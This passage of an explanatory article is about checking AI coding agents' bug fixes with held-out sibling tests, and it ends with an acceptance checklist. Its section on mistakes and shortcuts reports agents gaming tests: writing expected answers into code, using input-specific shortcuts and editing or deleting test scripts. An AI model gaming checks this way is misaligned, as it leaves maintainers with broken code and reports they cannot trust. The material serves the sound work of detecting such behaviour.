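Once the agent has finished, the tester puts the fix into a clean copy of the project and runs the shown test and the held-out sibling. Each can pass or fail, so there are four outcomes:

| Shown test | Sibling | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | The fix works in both conditions | Run the project's older tests, then read the change |
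| pass | fail | The fix is incomplete or causes a regression, or the sibling is faulty | Compare the sibling with the written requirement, and reject the fix if the sibling is fair |
| fail | pass | The reported fault is still there, or the shown test is faulty | Check whether the original code also passes the sibling |
| fail | fail | The fix doesn't work, or the set-up is broken | Run both tests on the reference fix to check the set-up, then send the fix back |

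A fix can easily fail the shown test but pass a sibling. The original refund code already passes the exact-limit test, so an agent that changed nothing would get this result.

A test can also end without a result, for example because a package is missing or the program runs out of time. This counts as neither a pass nor a failure, and the tester has to repair the setup and run the test again.

### How much a pass changes the odds

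Suppose that 70% of the fixes that pass the shown test are correct, and that a sibling rejects 60% of the wrong fixes and 5% of the correct ones. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. For 1,000 fixes that pass the shown test, they give:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the shown test | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Also pass the sibling | 665 | 120 | 785 |
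| Fail the sibling | 35 | 180 | 215 |

Of the 785 fixes that pass both tests, 665 (about 85%) are correct, compared with 70% before the sibling test. Of the 215 that fail the sibling test, 180 (about 84%) are wrong.

The result depends heavily on the starting share of correct fixes. Researchers have measured overfitting rates from about 10% to about 70%, which correspond to starting shares of 90% and 30%. After the same pass, the share of correct fixes would be about 96% in the first case and about 50% in the second.

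For several siblings, let c be the starting share of correct fixes, w the share of wrong fixes that each sibling rejects, and r the share of correct fixes that each rejects. After a fix passes n siblings,

share correct = c(1 − r)^n / [c(1 − r)^n + (1 − c)(1 − w)^n].

With the assumed numbers, the share is about 93% after two siblings and 97% after three. These figures are usually too high, because the formula assumes that each new sibling catches 60% of the wrong fixes that got past the others. Those fixes fail only in conditions the earlier siblings didn't cover, and a similar sibling won't cover them either. For example, a refund fix that uses the pre-discount price will pass any number of tests on orders without a discount.

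In the worst case, the second sibling catches none of the 120 remaining wrong fixes but still rejects 5% of the correct ones. The share of accepted fixes that are correct then falls from 84.7% to 84.0%. Three siblings that each reject a different 5% or so of the correct fixes would together reject about 14% of them.

Real tests can be much less fair than the assumed one. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on 82,579 fixes that the official tests had labelled correct or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of wrong fixes but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of wrong fixes and accepting 76.5% of correct ones.

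If 70% of all fixes were correct, about 91% of those that passed GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be correct, but so would more than half of those that didn't pass. With Claude Opus 4.8's tests, the figures would be 87% and roughly 40%. Automatically rejecting every fix that didn't pass would therefore discard many correct ones.

Validation would remove some of these bad tests. Only 59.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix, and a tester would discard the rest. Some unfair tests would still get through. For example, a bug in the web server Caddy stopped it from starting if a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test for this bug would have passed validation, but it also required an error when the setting was empty, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a correct fix. It also ignored the order of the addresses,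 so it accepted a fix that the official tests reject for getting the order wrong. The bug report doesn't mention the order, so the official tests may be wrong on that point.

### Why a valid failure says more than a pass

A correct fix has to work in every condition the requirement covers, so a single failure shows that a fix is wrong, provided the test is fair and the fix caused the failure. A pass shows only that the fix works in one more condition. Under the assumed rates, a failure is also stronger evidence than a pass. A wrong fix is 12 times as likely as a correct one to fail the sibling test (60% against 5%), but a correct fix is only about 2.4 times as likely as a wrong one to pass it (95% against 40%).

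*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. A database filter called `isnull` was supposed to accept only `True` or `False`. An agent added a check that the value was one of those two, along with a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the filter still accepted 1. Tests that try text values would pass, however many were run, but one test with the number 1 shows that the fix is wrong.

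Guo and colleagues also tried to judge fixes without the official tests. Their system first rejected submissions that changed no code or introduced certain obvious errors. For the rest, a model wrote a test, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the original code because the requested behaviour was missing. Fixes that failed this test were wrong 82% of the time, but fixes that passed were correct only 30% of the time.

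Failures look much more informative than passes in those percentages mainly because 89 of the 121 fixes (74%) were wrong. Rejecting fixes at random would have been right 74% of the time, and accepting them at random 26%. The tests improved on that by only 8 and 4 percentage points. The two rates also rest on about 20 fixes at most. The experiment is good evidence that passing one generated test is little proof that a fix is correct, but much weaker evidence that a failure on such a test can be trusted. Some of the generated tests also rejected the developers' own fix.

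One of the misleading passes came from django-12308, the JSON display bug. The generated test failed on the original code and passed on both the developers' fix and the agent's, so the system accepted the agent's fix. But the generated test covered only part of the required behaviour, and the agent's fix failed the official tests.

When no test settled the question, the system used a small language model to decide. It did this for 85 of the 121 fixes, and the model caused 19 of the system's 21 wrongful rejections. The sample contained 32 correct fixes, so the system rejected about two thirds of them.

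Reviewers did much better with decisive evidence. With organised but unchecked notes, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the wrong fixes but also rejected 62% of the correct ones. With the official test results, it judged every fix correctly. This is expected, because the official tests also defined which fixes were correct, but it suggests that finding a reliable test matters more than finding a better reviewer.

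If nobody has a valid test, the tester can leave the fix undecided until someone clarifies the requirement, which is often better than forcing a verdict. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) describes a system that can also skip a bug before the repair begins, if it predicts that the agent is unlikely to succeed. Skipping these bugs raised the success rate to 21%, and filtering the finished fixes raised it to 29%. Both steps spare developers from reading fixes that are probably wrong.

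### Mistakes, shortcuts and special cases

A failed sibling test doesn't show why the agent wrote the code as it did. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, studied the reasons using 154 hard programming-contest problems. They gave three coding agents a folder with some of each problem's tests, which the agents could read and edit, and held out a random 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem.

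Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. After reading them, Gabor and colleagues classed seven as reward hacking, such as code with the expected answers written into it. Three used a shortcut that worked only for some inputs. The other four were genuine attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Five of the seven reward hacks came from nine problems with faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid answers. On a problem like that, copying the expected answer may be the only way to pass.

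The held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. In three cases, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem in general but passed every visible and held-out test. A typical shortcut in the study works out the answer for small inputs and returns a fixed value, such as 0, for large ones. If 0 is right for every large input in the tests, holding out a random third of the tests won't expose the shortcut. A tester who picks a sibling by condition could include a large input whose correct answer isn't 0.

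Gabor and colleagues compared the held-out tests with two other ways of detecting such behaviour:

- **Checking for edits to the test files.** Only Gemini CLI changed or deleted these files. It usually deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up, and in one case it edited the script. All of these solutions were correct. This check is worth having, but it can't detect answers written into the solution itself.
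- **Asking a language model to read the code.** On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no known errors, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution. This was the most effective method in the study, but there were only 12 real cases to find, and people didn't systematically read the solutions that nothing had flagged.

Contest solutions are also short and self-contained. Gabor and colleagues note that *ImpossibleBench* found this kind of model review much less reliable on SWE-bench. If a model flags a fix as suspicious on a real project, that is a good reason to read the fix more closely, but the judgement of whether its behaviour is right should still be based on the sibling test.

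### What passing tests don't settle

A fix can remove the bug and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds 303 repair tasks around requirements taken from real review comments. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the additional requirement. In one task, a program that exported data tables silently accepted data types it couldn't handle. The fix had to raise an error, and the additional requirement was that the error message name the unsupported type.

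Four models produced 644 fixes that passed the tests for the bug, but 221 of these (34.3%) broke the additional requirement stated in the agents' instructions. The best model, GPT-5.5, broke it in 67 of 227 otherwise successful fixes (29.5%). That rate rose to 45.4% when He and colleagues left the requirement out of its instructions.

When the requirement was stated, the share of tasks in which the agent fixed the bug at all fell by 0.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 3.3 to 9.9 points for the other models. But the share that met both requirements rose for all four models, so it is still better to state the requirement. He and colleagues planted the bugs themselves and adapted the requirements to new projects, so 34.3% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work.

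All of the requirements in *SWE-Gate* can be tested once someone has stated them. Other questions need a person's judgement, such as whether the code is easy to read, follows the project's style, or changes more than it needs to.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written fixes, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests.

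METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them which ones these were, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model at 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. The adjustment allows for disagreement between reviewers, but the comparison with people is still unfair because human developers had usually revised their fixes after feedback, while each model had one attempt.

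The maintainers rejected about half of the fixes, but not always because the code was functionally wrong. They chose a main reason for each rejection: the fix didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Better tests might have caught the first two kinds of fault. According to The Decoder, many of the rejections came from functional errors, not style. The mix of reasons varied between models. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but reviewers also found more cases in which its fix didn't solve the reported problem.

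METR also tried a looser standard, counting a fix as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptable. The models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests, so minor complaints can't explain the whole gap. Later models have overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the study, so current agents may do better.

Some newer benchmarks try to grade this kind of quality directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes one that combines held-out tests with a marking scheme written by maintainers, covering regressions, style and the project's conventions. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that its developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. A team can do something simpler by listing its reviewers' most common complaints and giving the list to the agent.

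### The objection that strict tests reject good fixes

Each held-out test adds a chance of rejecting a correct fix, and Aggarwal and Hu write that a failing patch "proves nothing on its own". On the SWE-bench Verified tasks they flagged as over-specified, the 30 best submissions succeeded 31% of the time on average, compared with 88% on the other tasks. If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as a success, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks.

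Sibling tests are especially open to this objection because they deliberately go beyond the reported case. In one Django bug report, the `add` template filter returned nothing when it joined ordinary text to "lazy" text, which Django works out only when needed. The developers' tests also required two lazy whole numbers to add up outside the filter. An agent could repair the filter completely and still fail. The extra test changes a condition, as a sibling should, but it checks behavior outside the requirement.

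The objection is a good argument against rejecting fixes automatically, but it is less convincing if someone validates the test and reads each failure. In the example with assumed numbers, a reviewer would read 215 failures, find 180 wrong fixes and keep the 35 correct ones. That is about 1.2 failures for each wrong fix caught. The team would also have to write between five and six siblings for each wrong fix caught, which is probably more work than reading the failures. This effort isn't worth it for a spelling mistake on an internal page, but it very likely is for code that pays refunds.

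METR's study suggests that wrongful rejections may be less common than Aggarwal and Hu's results imply. Maintainers reviewed 31 fixes, covering 27 issues, that the benchmark's tests had rejected, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue. However, METR didn't choose these fixes at random, and the sample is too small to settle the question.

The objection has more force against benchmark scores, because a benchmark usually counts a failure without anyone reading it.

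### An acceptance checklist

How much checking a fix deserves depends on what a mistake would cost. If a mistake would be cheap and easy to undo, these checks are enough:

1. The shown test fails on the original code and passes on the fix.
2. The project's older tests still pass, except where the requirement calls for a change.
3. Someone has read the fix and looked for edited tests, special cases for the shown values, early returns and unrelated changes.

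If customers or other developers rely on the code, add these:

4. At least one sibling aimed at the fault and one guarding test pass on the fix. The tester wrote both before reading it.
5. Someone has compared every failure with the written requirement.
6. The fix follows the project's rules, and a maintainer is willing to look after the code.

If a mistake could lose money, expose private data or destroy records, add these as well:

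7. The siblings cover different kinds of condition, including other callers and boundaries, so they are less likely to miss the same faults.
8. The tester has tried each sibling on a deliberately wrong fix and on a second correct one.
9. A second person has worked out the expected results from the requirement.
10. The team can undo the change quickly, and someone will watch the results after release.

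The refund bug belongs in the last group. If the accounts department can't say whether a refund the bank rejected counts towards the limit, the team should hold back any fix that changes that behaviour until someone decides.

### What a reported success rate should disclose

A figure such as "85% of fixes were correct" means little by itself. Someone judging it needs to know:

- how the team chose the bugs, and whether the rate covers all of them or only those whose fix passed the shown test
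- which model and agent program it used, and how many attempts each bug got
- what the agent could see, including tests, test results, project history and the web
- who wrote the held-out tests, when, and which known versions of the code they tried them on
- how many failures turned out to be the test's fault, and what happened to runs without a result
- whether "correct" means that the fix passed tests, matched a reference fix or satisfied a maintainer

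The wording of the task also affects the result. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites an earlier inspection of 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, in which 10% of the bug reports lacked necessary information, such as an exact name that the tests required. Adding the missing details makes the task fairer but also changes it, so the review recommends reporting the source and date of any added requirements. In *SWE-Gate*, GPT-5.5 met both requirements in 41.3% of tasks when it had only the bug report and in 52.8% when it also had the additional requirement.

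For an invented team, a useful report might read as follows:

> We picked 120 bugs at random from last year's reports. The agent had one attempt at each. It could run the shown test and the older tests, but had no access to the web or to later versions of the code. Of its fixes, 100 passed the shown test. We ran two sibling tests on each of these. A tester had written the siblings from the requirement beforehand and tried them on the original code and a known correct fix. Both siblings passed on 82 fixes. We read the other 18 and found 15 wrong fixes and 3 unfair tests.

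A reader can tell from this that 85 of the 100 fixes survived, and that the underlying survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91% given the sample size. The reader can also see that nobody has reviewed the code of the 82 fixes that passed, so some may still be wrong in conditions that neither sibling test covered.
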